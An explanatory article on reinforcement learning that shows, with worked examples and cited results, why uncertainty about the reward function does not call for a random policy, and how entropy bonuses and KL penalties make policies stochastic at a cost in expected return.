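# Why uncertainty about the reward does not by itself call for a random policy

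## What do an uncertain reward and a random policy mean?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. Its textbook theory takes the reward as given. In practice, an agent may have to work out what it should pursue, for instance by watching what people do, and may end up with several candidate reward functions without knowing which is correct. This uncertainty is separate from randomness in how the agent acts, and does not by itself give the agent a reason to hedge by acting partly at random. The two are easy to confuse because many widely used training methods produce agents that act partly at random, and this randomness can be mistaken for a sign of uncertainty about the reward.

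### The decision problem

An agent makes choices, and the environment is everything those choices act on. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent then receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an online shop. The state is what the retailer knows about a customer, including the contents of the shopping cart. The action is the next advertisement to show. The customer then adds a product, keeps browsing or checks out. The reward is the profit, which the retailer receives at checkout.

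A Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes this. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible starting state, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A state that records only the cart breaks this rule if customers grow tired of advertisements. The usual fix is to add the number of advertisements so far to the state.

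The return is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Because customers are unpredictable, the return from any single run depends partly on luck, so the standard aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. Murphy notes that this is a case of the maximum expected utility principle, the usual rule in decision theory for choosing under uncertainty.

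A policy, usually written π(a | s), is a rule that gives, for each situation, either an action or a probability for each action. A sharp, or deterministic, policy puts probability one on a single action in each situation. A stochastic policy gives more than one action a positive probability in some situation. A situation can be the whole history of what the agent has seen, but in an ordinary MDP, where the agent sees the state, it needs only the current state.

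One more quantity does most of the work in the theory. The action value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A retailer might compute it for each advertisement: show this one now, carry on as usual afterwards, and see what profit to expect. The expected return from a state is then the average of its action values, weighted by the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions:

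V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a)

When the reward in an MDP is known, some deterministic policy attains the highest expected return, so a stochastic policy is not needed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recall this classical result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The question is whether uncertainty about the reward changes it.

### Being unsure of the reward

Bayesian reinforcement learning uses probabilities to represent what an agent doesn't know. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues observe that most of the model-based work treats the transition probabilities as unknown and the reward as known, on the grounds that designers can set the reward from their knowledge of the domain. That is reasonable for a shop that wants profit, but less so when the aim is "do what this person wants", which is hard to write down as a function.

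Inverse reinforcement learning starts from that harder case and tries to infer a reward function from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Behaviour never fully determines the reward function. For example, a reward function that is constant everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that the reward remains underdetermined even when the observer knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities and the general form of the objective that produced them. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 unknowns and 30 independent numbers, which leaves 10 numbers free however long the observer watches the same behaviour in the same environment.

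So the observer is left with a range of candidates, and probabilities are a natural way to keep track of them. The prior is the probability the agent gives each candidate reward function before seeing any evidence. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were correct. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior:

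P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

where R is a reward function and D the data. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the use of this formula for learning rewards from demonstrations to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007. The reward posterior is the resulting probability distribution over candidate reward functions. Each candidate is a complete function, with a reward for every action in every state, and the assumption is that exactly one of them is correct. In the words of *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the true reward is "fixed but unknown". The probabilities describe the agent's information, and the reward itself does not fluctuate.

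### A small example

For example, an agent might choose once among three actions, A, B and C. There is one state and one step, so the return equals the reward. The agent considers two hypotheses about the reward function. Under hypothesis 1, A gives a reward of 10 and B gives 0. Under hypothesis 2, A gives 0 and B gives 10. C gives 6 under both.

The agent gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.55. Here is one way it could have got there. It began with even odds and then consulted an informant who is right 55 times in 100, and the informant named hypothesis 1. Bayes' rule gives

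(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.55.

The mean reward of an action is the average of its rewards under the candidate functions, weighted by the reward posterior. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the mean reward function as R̄. For A, the mean is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5, and the same calculation gives the means for the other two actions.

| Action | Reward under hypothesis 1 (probability 0.55) | Reward under hypothesis 2 (probability 0.45) | Mean reward |
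|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5.5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

### Four things called randomness

The probabilities discussed so far do not all measure the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) sorts uncertainty by its source, using the example of an agent built to play arcade games. If the game is Tetris, the shape of the next piece remains random however well the agent knows the game. The paper calls this aleatoric uncertainty. The designer may not know in advance which game the agent will face, which is epistemic uncertainty. The agent's program may also draw random numbers to select actions, which the paper calls algorithmic uncertainty.

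Chance in the environment and the agent's uncertainty about the reward can look identical. If A were a lottery ticket that paid 10 with a chance of 0.55, its mean reward would be 5.5, as in the table. An agent that maximises expected return and chooses only once would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. The difference matters once the agent chooses repeatedly and sees the payoffs. If the agent is uncertain about a fixed reward, as in the table, trying A once would show it which hypothesis is correct, and it could then predict every later payoff. The lottery ticket's payoffs would stay unpredictable however often the agent tried it. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between epistemic uncertainty about a predicted reward, which comes from limited information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible.

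Uncertainty about which policy is best is different from a random policy, though people easily confuse the two. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* that when the rewards are random variables under the agent's beliefs, the optimal policy is a random variable too. Their example is a corridor with a reward of either +1 or −1 at the far end, at even odds, and a very small penalty for each step towards it. The agent can leave at any time without penalty. If the reward is +1, the best policy is to walk the whole way, and if it is −1, the best policy is to leave at once. Even odds about the reward therefore become even odds about which of these two deterministic policies is best.

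In the three-action example, A is the best action with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. C is not the best action under any hypothesis, but it has the highest expected reward. The action most likely to be best can therefore differ from the action with the highest expected reward.

The last of the four, random action choice, is the only one that belongs to the policy itself. In a simple version, the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action that currently looks best, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. Murphy tabulates the rule for two actions with ε = 0.1. The better-looking action gets a probability of 0.95 whether the estimated rewards are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. The designer sets the amount of randomness, and it does not indicate how sure the agent is.

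The random policy can also belong to the demonstrator an agent learns from. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method assumes that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy, choosing better actions more often but not always, because otherwise a single mistake could rule out the true reward function. This assumption does not make the learning agent's own policy random.

A designer can choose to make an agent's action probabilities depend on its beliefs. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, does this by drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) describes this as matching, because the agent takes each action with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is optimal. In the example, it would take A 55 per cent of the time, B 45 per cent of the time, and C never. *A Survey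 of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts this with selecting the action that has the highest expected return, and calls the matching rule a heuristic for balancing exploration (trying things out) against exploitation (using what one already knows). The matching rule is a design choice that having a posterior does not require.

### Measuring randomness

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

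H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Take a policy that chooses A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Lu and colleagues read entropy as the expected number of bits needed to identify the outcome, and here one can check that directly. Ask "Was it A?" and, if not, "Was it B?", and the average number of questions is one and a half. A uniform policy over the three actions has the highest possible entropy, about 1.58 bits. A sharp policy has an entropy of zero, because there is nothing left to ask. (Formulas in reinforcement learning mostly use natural logarithms, which multiply all these figures by about 0.69.)

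The same formula applies to any distribution, so the entropy of an agent's beliefs is easily confused with the entropy of its policy. The agent's beliefs about the reward, at 0.55 and 0.45, have an entropy of about 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two hypotheses, but this does not constrain the entropy of its policy. An agent could hold these beliefs and follow a deterministic policy, which has zero entropy, or it could know the reward exactly and still choose uniformly among the three actions. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, surveys the many quantities that researchers call entropy, from that of a robot controller's actions to that of a language model's next-word choices, and warns that they are mathematically related but not interchangeable.

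An entropy bonus is a term added to the reward in the agent's objective that grows with the randomness of the agent's action choice. The weight on that term is called the temperature, and a higher temperature gives a more random policy.

Suppose there is no such bonus, and the agent with the three actions wants only the highest expected reward. It could take A, the best action under the likelier hypothesis. It could split its choices between A and B in proportion to its beliefs. It could take C, which is not the best action under either hypothesis, or give all three some probability because it cannot tell which reward function is correct. Which should it do, and does its uncertainty give it any reason to choose at random?

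## Why does averaging over possible rewards lead to a definite action?

The agent should take C every time. Suppose it takes A with probability a, B with probability b and C with probability c. Its expected reward is then

5.5a + 4.5b + 6c = 6 − 0.5a − 1.5b

because the three probabilities add up to one. Any probability that the agent moves from C to A or B lowers the total. Choosing uniformly among the three actions gives 5.33, and splitting the choice between A and B in proportion to the agent's beliefs gives 5.05.

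The argument above covers a single choice. Over many steps, a random choice in one state also affects which states the agent reaches later, so the argument needs two parts. First, only the mean reward matters to an agent that maximises expected return. Second, at least one deterministic policy is optimal for the mean reward. Both parts assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and gets no new evidence about the reward while it acts.

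### Counting visits

The proof starts by describing a policy by how often it leads the agent to do each thing. The visit frequency of action a in state s is

m(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

which is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Researchers usually call m the occupancy measure. The expected return is a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities, but Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, show that it is a simple function of the visit frequencies:

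expected return = Σ m(s, a) R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The formula groups the rewards by where the agent earns them instead of by when. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it, this abstracts away the recursive structure of the expected return.

For example, an agent might start in a room with a one-way door. At each step it can stay or leave, and if it leaves, it spends the rest of its time in a second room. With γ = 0.9, three policies have these visit frequencies:

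| Policy | Staying in the first room | Leaving | Being in the second room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 |

Each row adds up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

### Averaging the rewards first

Now let the agent be unsure of the reward. It has candidate reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, with posterior probabilities P(R₁), P(R₂) and so on. Its expected return, averaged over its beliefs, is

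Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) Σ m(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ m(s, a) Σᵢ P(Rᵢ) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ m(s, a) R̄(s, a)

The first step is to swap the order of the two sums. This is valid because the visit frequencies depend on the policy and the transition probabilities, not on which reward function is correct. The inner sum is then the mean reward R̄.

In the two-room example, suppose staying in the first room gives a reward of 2 per step under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2. The second room gives 1 per step under both, and leaving gives 0. If hypothesis 1 again has a probability of 0.55, always staying has an expected return of 20 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, which averages 11. Multiplying the mean reward for staying, 1.1, by the discounted number of visits, 10, also gives 11.

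So the agent faces an ordinary MDP with R̄ as its reward function. Disagreement among the candidate rewards has no further effect on how it ranks policies. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, note that when the transitions are known, value iteration then finds a policy that is optimal for the whole distribution over rewards. Value iteration is a standard algorithm that starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, until the values converge. The agent then takes the action with the highest value in each state.

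The agent has to average the rewards before it plans. If it planned for only the most probable reward function, it would take A in the three-action example, and its expected reward would be 5.5 instead of 6. It also has no reason to copy randomness in the behaviour it learned from. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that watches an expert who chooses partly at random, and then plans for the expected reward under its posterior. With enough knowledge, the learner can achieve a higher expected return than the expert, because the expert sometimes takes inferior actions.

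The mean reward can be enough to determine what the agent should do, even when the agent is also unsure how the environment works. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) study agents that learn a reward posterior from demonstrations and never see a reward when they act. In one test, a tiger is behind one door and gold is behind another, and the agent can listen before opening either. The demonstrators knew where the tiger was, so they never listened, and their behaviour doesn't show how much reward the agent loses by listening. The researchers therefore gave the agent a prior over the reward for listening. Because the objective is linear in the reward, only the mean of that prior affects what the agent should do.

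This swap assumes that the reward function does not depend on the unknown transitions. If the agent believed the two were linked, the visit frequencies would vary with the reward function and the swap would fail. A deterministic policy would still suffice, but for the more general reason given below.

### The theorem of Ramachandran and Amir

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same linearity to prove a theorem about policy loss, which is the value an agent gives up by following a policy π when the correct reward function is R. They define it as

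‖V\*(R) − V^π(R)‖ₚ

Here V\*(R) lists the best achievable value from each starting state, and V^π(R) lists the values that π achieves. The number p determines how we combine the losses from different starting states. With p = 1 we add them up, and with p = 2 we take the square root of the sum of their squares. By the theorem, the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss for all p.

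For a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights do not depend on R. The policy's expected value is therefore its value under the mean reward, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state. The optimal value V\*(R) does not depend on what the agent does, so this policy also has the smallest expected loss from every starting state.

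That finishes the proof if p = 1 or if there is only one starting state. For larger p the theorem can fail. Suppose there are two starting states, each with a single choice between actions X and Y, and hypothesis 1 has a probability of 0.49. In both states Y pays 1 under hypothesis 1 and nothing under hypothesis 2. X pays nothing under hypothesis 1, and under hypothesis 2 it pays 1 in the first state and 0.9 in the second. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward takes X in the first state (0.51 against 0.49) and Y in the second (0.49 against 0.459). Compare it with a policy that takes X in both:

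| Policy | Losses under hypothesis 1 | Losses under hypothesis 2 | Expected loss, p = 1 | Expected loss, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y (optimal for the mean reward) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0.9 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| X in both | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.98 | 0.693 |

With p = 2, two losses of 1 under the same hypothesis count as 1.41 instead of 2, which favours a policy whose losses occur under the same hypothesis. Expected return counts these losses in full, so the error does not affect an agent that maximises expected return.

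Ramachandran and Amir also define a policy as a map from states to actions, so their theorem compares deterministic policies only with one another. Showing that random policies have no advantage requires a separate argument.

### Why some sharp policy is best

An agent can't choose its visit frequencies freely. None can be negative, and in every state they must balance:

Σₐ m(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) m(s′, a′)

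The left side is how often the agent is in state s. On the right are ρ(s), the probability of starting there, and the discounted rate at which the agent arrives from other states or from s itself. Wu and colleagues show that any set of numbers that meets these conditions belongs to some policy. To recover the policy, divide m(s, a) by the total for the state, which gives the probability of taking action a there. (In a state that the agent never visits, any action probabilities will do.)

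Because the conditions are linear, the achievable visit frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, such as a polygon or a cube. In the example with two rooms, it is a line segment with "always stay" at one end and "leave at once" at the other. The coin-tossing policy lies between them, and its visit frequencies are 1/11 of those for always staying plus 10/11 of those for leaving at once. Always staying has an expected return of 11 and leaving at once has an expected return of 9, so the coin-tossing policy gets 1/11 × 11 + 10/11 × 9 ≈ 9.18.

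Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its corners. The expected return is linear in the visit frequencies, so the expected return at any point is the same weighted average of the expected returns at those corners. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the best corner is at least as good as every other point.

The corners are sharp policies, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) and *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) both give as a known result. With n states there are n balance equations, and a standard fact about linear programming is that a corner has no more positive entries than there are equations. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive entry, because the agent must do something there. If it visits all n states, each state therefore gets exactly one positive entry, so the agent takes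 a single action in each. If it never visits some states, we can drop them and their equations, repeat the count, and assign any single action to each dropped state.

According to the economics survey, David Blackwell proved a stronger result in 1965. In a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy, which picks a single action in each state, is optimal from every starting state. Finding it by checking every deterministic policy quickly becomes impractical, since 10 states with 4 actions each already allow more than a million. In an example from the planning paper, all of these policies have different expected totals. A random first step leads to one of m states, each twice as likely as the one before, and the agent then chooses a final payoff of 0 or 1. With three states, the eight deterministic policies have expected totals from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7.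 Value iteration avoids checking every policy by improving the choice in each state separately.

### A random rule is an average of sharp rules

The argument about corners works only if rewards add up over time. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf mention an agent whose rewards don't. It collects gold coins in a maze full of traps, and its utility is the logarithm of the number it has when it gets out. Going from 1 coin to 2 is worth as much as going from 10 to 20, so the value of a coin depends on how many the agent already holds. Acting at random still doesn't help this agent, or any other agent that maximises expected utility.

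Imagine that the agent makes all its random draws before it starts. For every history it might experience, it draws an action with the probabilities its policy prescribes, and writes the action down. The finished list is a sharp rule. The expected utility of the random policy is the average over all possible lists, weighted by the probability of drawing each one. At least one list is as good as the average, so the agent can follow that list and do without the random draws. (This step requires an agent that can tell its histories apart, which an agent with limited memory may be unable to do.)

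*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, proves the finite version of this for a statistician who sees one piece of data and then acts. Every randomised rule is a weighted average of non-randomised ones, and the weight of each is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The notes include an example with two urns:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
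|---|---|---|---|
| Urn 1 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| Urn 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and the statistician must guess which urn it came from. Wrongly guessing urn 2 costs 10, and wrongly guessing urn 1 costs 6. A rule consists of three numbers, the probabilities of guessing urn 1 after a red, a blue and a green ball. If the urns are equally likely, the expected cost is

5 + 0.7 d(red) + 0.2 d(blue) − 2.9 d(green)

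The best rule sets each probability to 0 if its coefficient is positive and to 1 if its coefficient is negative. So the statistician guesses urn 1 after a green ball and urn 2 otherwise, at an expected cost of 2.1. After a blue ball, the statistician is still uncertain, since the probability that it came from urn 1 is one third, but randomising would increase the expected cost.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, expresses the general point as a condition on how an agent values its options. If V is the value of a possibly random choice, and δ₁ and δ₂ are two such choices, randomising can't be strictly better as long as

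V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂)

for every r between 0 and 1. In words, a mixture is never worth more than the average of its ingredients. Expected utility meets the condition with an exact equality. An argument that randomness is strictly better must therefore use a different measure of value or reject one of the premises.

According to Icard, those premises are that the agent has probabilities for the things it is unsure of, and that the consequences of an action do not depend on whether the agent chose it at random. The second premise fails in rock-paper-scissors if the opponent learns the player's probabilities before choosing a move. The player should then mix all three moves equally, because the opponent can exploit any other mixture. An unknown reward function satisfies the second premise because it does not depend on how the agent makes its choice.

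### Hedging without randomness

An agent that is unsure of the reward may well want to hedge, and in the three-action example C is a hedge. It pays 6 whichever hypothesis is correct. Tossing a fair coin between A and B looks like a hedge too, as its expected reward is also the same under both hypotheses, but that reward is only 5. (Its appeal is stronger for an agent that cares about the worst case instead of the average.)

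The agent does not always prefer the hedge. If hypothesis 1 has probability p, the mean rewards are 10p for A, 10(1 − p) for B and 6 for C:

| Probability of hypothesis 1 | A | B | C | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6 | B |
| 0.39 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 | B |
| 0.41 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 6 | C |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6 | C |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 6 | C |
| 0.61 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 6 | A |

As p rises, the best action changes from B to C at 0.4 and from C to A at 0.6. The agent switches completely each time, with no stage where it mostly takes C and occasionally takes A. This result also doesn't depend on having a good hedge. If C's reward were only 4, the agent would switch directly from B to A at p = 0.5.

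Cao and colleagues note that this lack of smoothness is a general feature of ordinary MDPs, in which a small change in the reward can change the action. Near a threshold, an agent with a slightly wrong belief loses little reward itself. If p should be 0.61 and the agent has it at 0.59, it takes C and loses 0.1 in expected reward. Others may lose more. Wu and colleagues analyse a network defender who sets up decoys for an attacker and benefits only if the attacker goes for them. Since the attacker's best response can change abruptly, a small error about what the attacker values can greatly reduce the defender's payoff.

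### When two actions tie

When p is exactly 0.6, A and C both have a mean reward of 6, and so does every mixture of the two. A random policy is then optimal, but only because the deterministic policies it mixes are also optimal. In the polytope, a tie means that a whole edge or face has the highest expected return, including its corners, which are deterministic policies.

Actions usually tie only by exact coincidence. The statistician with the urns is indifferent after a blue ball only if the prior probability of urn 1 is exactly 6/11. In Icard's example, a rock-paper-scissors player thinks the opponent is equally likely to choose any move, so all strategies are equally good, including the fully random one. If the player thinks rock is even slightly more likely than paper or scissors, always choosing paper is strictly better than any mixture.

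When actions tie in expected reward, a preference for randomness can also come from the objective rather than from uncertainty about the reward. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers several equally likely reward functions, each of which rewards only one action, different for each function. With two such functions, a policy that draws one action succeeds half the time, however it divides its probability between the two actions. The paper changes the objective so that the policy draws several actions independently and only the best one counts. With two draws, a policy that always picks the same action still succeeds half the time, but one that divides its probability equally succeeds three quarters of the time. The uncertainty about the reward is the same under both objectives, so the advantage of the equal split comes from the changed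 objective. Even under that objective, an agent that could choose the pair of actions directly would pick one of each and always succeed.

### What uncertainty still costs

Uncertainty about the reward lowers the reward an agent can expect, and acting at random does not reduce that loss. An agent that knew which hypothesis was correct would take A or B accordingly and get 10, while the uncertain agent takes C and gets 6. The difference of 4 is the uncertain agent's regret, which is the gap between its expected performance and that of an agent that knows the truth from the start. Acting at random in proportion to its beliefs would raise the regret to 4.95.

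The mean reward alone is not enough to calculate this loss. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy points out that replacing an uncertain reward with its expected value preserves the expected utility of every policy but does not preserve regret, because the reference agent changes too. It still knows how the environment behaves, but it evaluates rewards as if it were uncertain about them. In the three-action example, it would take C and get 6, so the uncertain agent would appear to have no regret.

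In Kosoy's example, an agent starts in a state worth ½ and at every later step lands in a state worth either 1 or 0. One of its two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, but it doesn't know which is which, and it never observes anything that would tell it. If both possibilities are equally likely, its expected reward is ½ at every step whatever it does. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 5. An agent that knew which action was which would get ½ + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, so the uninformed agent's expected regret is 4.5. If the rewards are averaged first, the agent it is compared with also gets 5, and the regret becomes zero. Kosoy concludes that an analysis of regret has to keep the original, uncertain reward.

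Regret also limits how much information is worth. The agent with three actions should give up at most 4 units of reward to learn which hypothesis is correct. Less reliable information is worth less, and may be worth nothing. The informant who is right 55 times in 100 raised the probability of the named hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.55, but C remained the best action whichever hypothesis was named. An informant who is right 80 times in 100 would raise it to 0.8. The agent would then take A or B and expect a reward of 8, which is 2 more than from C, so this advice would be worth 2.

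## What does an entropy bonus do to the policy?

An entropy bonus leads an agent to give every action some probability, however poor the action is and however sure the agent is of the rewards. In the three-action example, an agent that maximises expected reward takes C every time. With an entropy bonus at temperature τ, an agent that chooses once among actions with values Q(a) instead maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) + τH(π)

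where H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), with natural logarithms. At a temperature of 1, always taking C scores 6, because a sharp policy has no entropy. If the agent moves one per cent of its probability from C to B, the worst of the three, its expected reward falls by 0.015 but its entropy rises by 0.056, so the total goes up. A small enough shift has the same effect at any positive temperature, because the entropy curve is infinitely steep where a probability is zero.

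### Deriving the softmax policy

The probabilities must add up to one. To handle this constraint, we add λ(1 − Σ π(a)) to the objective, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

Q(a) − τ(log π(a) + 1) − λ = 0

Since τ and λ are the same for every action, log π(a) equals Q(a)/τ plus a constant. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

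This is the softmax policy, also known as the Boltzmann policy. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to a quick way of checking that it is the maximum. For any policy π, the objective equals

τ log Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ) − τ KL(π ‖ softmax)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a)), measures how far the distribution π is from π′. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The other term does not depend on π, so only the softmax policy attains the maximum.

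With mean rewards of 5.5, 4.5 and 6 and a temperature of 1, the softmax policy takes A with probability 0.33, B with probability 0.12 and C with probability 0.55. Its expected reward is 5.65 and its entropy is 0.95, for a total of 6.60. A uniform policy has a total of 6.43.

Nachum and colleagues say the policy is no longer sharp because the entropy term "prefers the use of policies with more uncertainty". By "uncertainty" they mean randomness in the action.

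### Planning ahead with a bonus

Over several steps the agent can expect further bonuses later, so its action values have to include them. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard equations:

V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Together they make up the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest of the action values. The log-sum-exp expression is a smoothed version of that maximum. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) notes that with n actions and a temperature of 1, the smoothed maximum is never less than the ordinary one and never more than log n above it. At other temperatures, the upper limit on this gap is τ log n. Value iteration still works if the smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one, and the policy in each state is the softmax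 of the resulting action values.

Because later bonuses count, the agent may head for states where it has many options, even if the reward there is lower. In the two-room example, staying in the first room gives a mean reward of 1.1 per step, against 1 in the second room, so without a bonus the agent should always stay, for an expected return of 11. At a temperature of 1, if there is only one thing to do in the second room, the agent leaves the first with a probability of about 0.07 at each step, and its expected return is 10.16. If the second room instead has three buttons with the same effect, and the agent presses one at each step, the reward there is still 1, but choosing among the buttons at random earns a bonus of log 3 per step. The probability of leaving rises to 0.57, and the expected return falls to 9.14.

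*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the same effect with two learning algorithms. In a small test problem, one range of actions leads to a state with a higher return, and another leads to a state with a lower return but a higher total once the entropy bonuses are added. Soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus entropy, learned a policy centred on the wrong range. PPO, which the paper uses for comparison, learned the right one. So the bonus can change which action the agent takes most often, as well as add noise around the best action.

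### Penalising distance from a reference policy

Many methods replace the bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀, so that the agent maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Lagrange derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out for this case, now gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/τ)

Pitis (2026) observes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that this is the form used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of their answers.

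If π₀ is uniform over n actions, the KL divergence is log n − H(π), so penalizing it is the same as adding the entropy bonus, apart from a constant. Other reference policies can pull the agent far from the best action. If the reference policy takes A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, then at a temperature of 1 the agent takes A with probability 0.80, B with probability 0.04 and C, the best action, with probability only 0.16. The agent also never takes an action that the reference policy never takes, so a sharp reference policy makes the agent's policy sharp too.

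van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, give an example in which the reward is fully known and no sharp policy is optimal. An agent can go right, which takes it to its goal, or left, which brings it back to where it started. Each move costs 1. The reference policy chooses left and right equally often. Without the penalty, the agent should obviously go right. With it, some chance of going left is better at every positive temperature. At a temperature of 1, the soft Bellman equation gives a probability of 0.18 for going left, which lengthens the average journey from 1 step to 1.23.

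A different penalty can remove the randomness. In *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, Still and Precup penalise the information that the agent's action carries about the state, arguing that a policy that makes fewer distinctions between states is simpler to implement. The solution has the same form as above, with the agent's own average action probabilities in place of π₀. But the three-action example has only one state, so the action can carry no information about it. The penalty is therefore zero for every policy, and always taking C is optimal at any temperature.

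### What the bonus costs

The entropy bonus is not reward, so the agent pays for it with expected return. With n actions in each state, the loss is at most

τ log n / (1 − γ)

Pitis writes this bound as log n / (β(1 − γ)), where β = 1/τ is the inverse temperature. The bound holds because the softmax policy has the highest total of return and bonuses, so its total is at least the return of the best sharp policy, which earns no bonuses. The softmax policy's bonuses are worth at most τ log n per step, or τ log n / (1 − γ) over time, so its return is at most this far below the best return. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) uses the same argument for the KL penalty.

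For the three-action example, where there is only one step and the bound is τ log 3, the figures are:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Expected reward | Loss | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 5.997 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 5.82 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 5.65 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 5.51 | 0.49 | 2.20 |
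| 10 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 5.37 | 0.63 | 10.99 |

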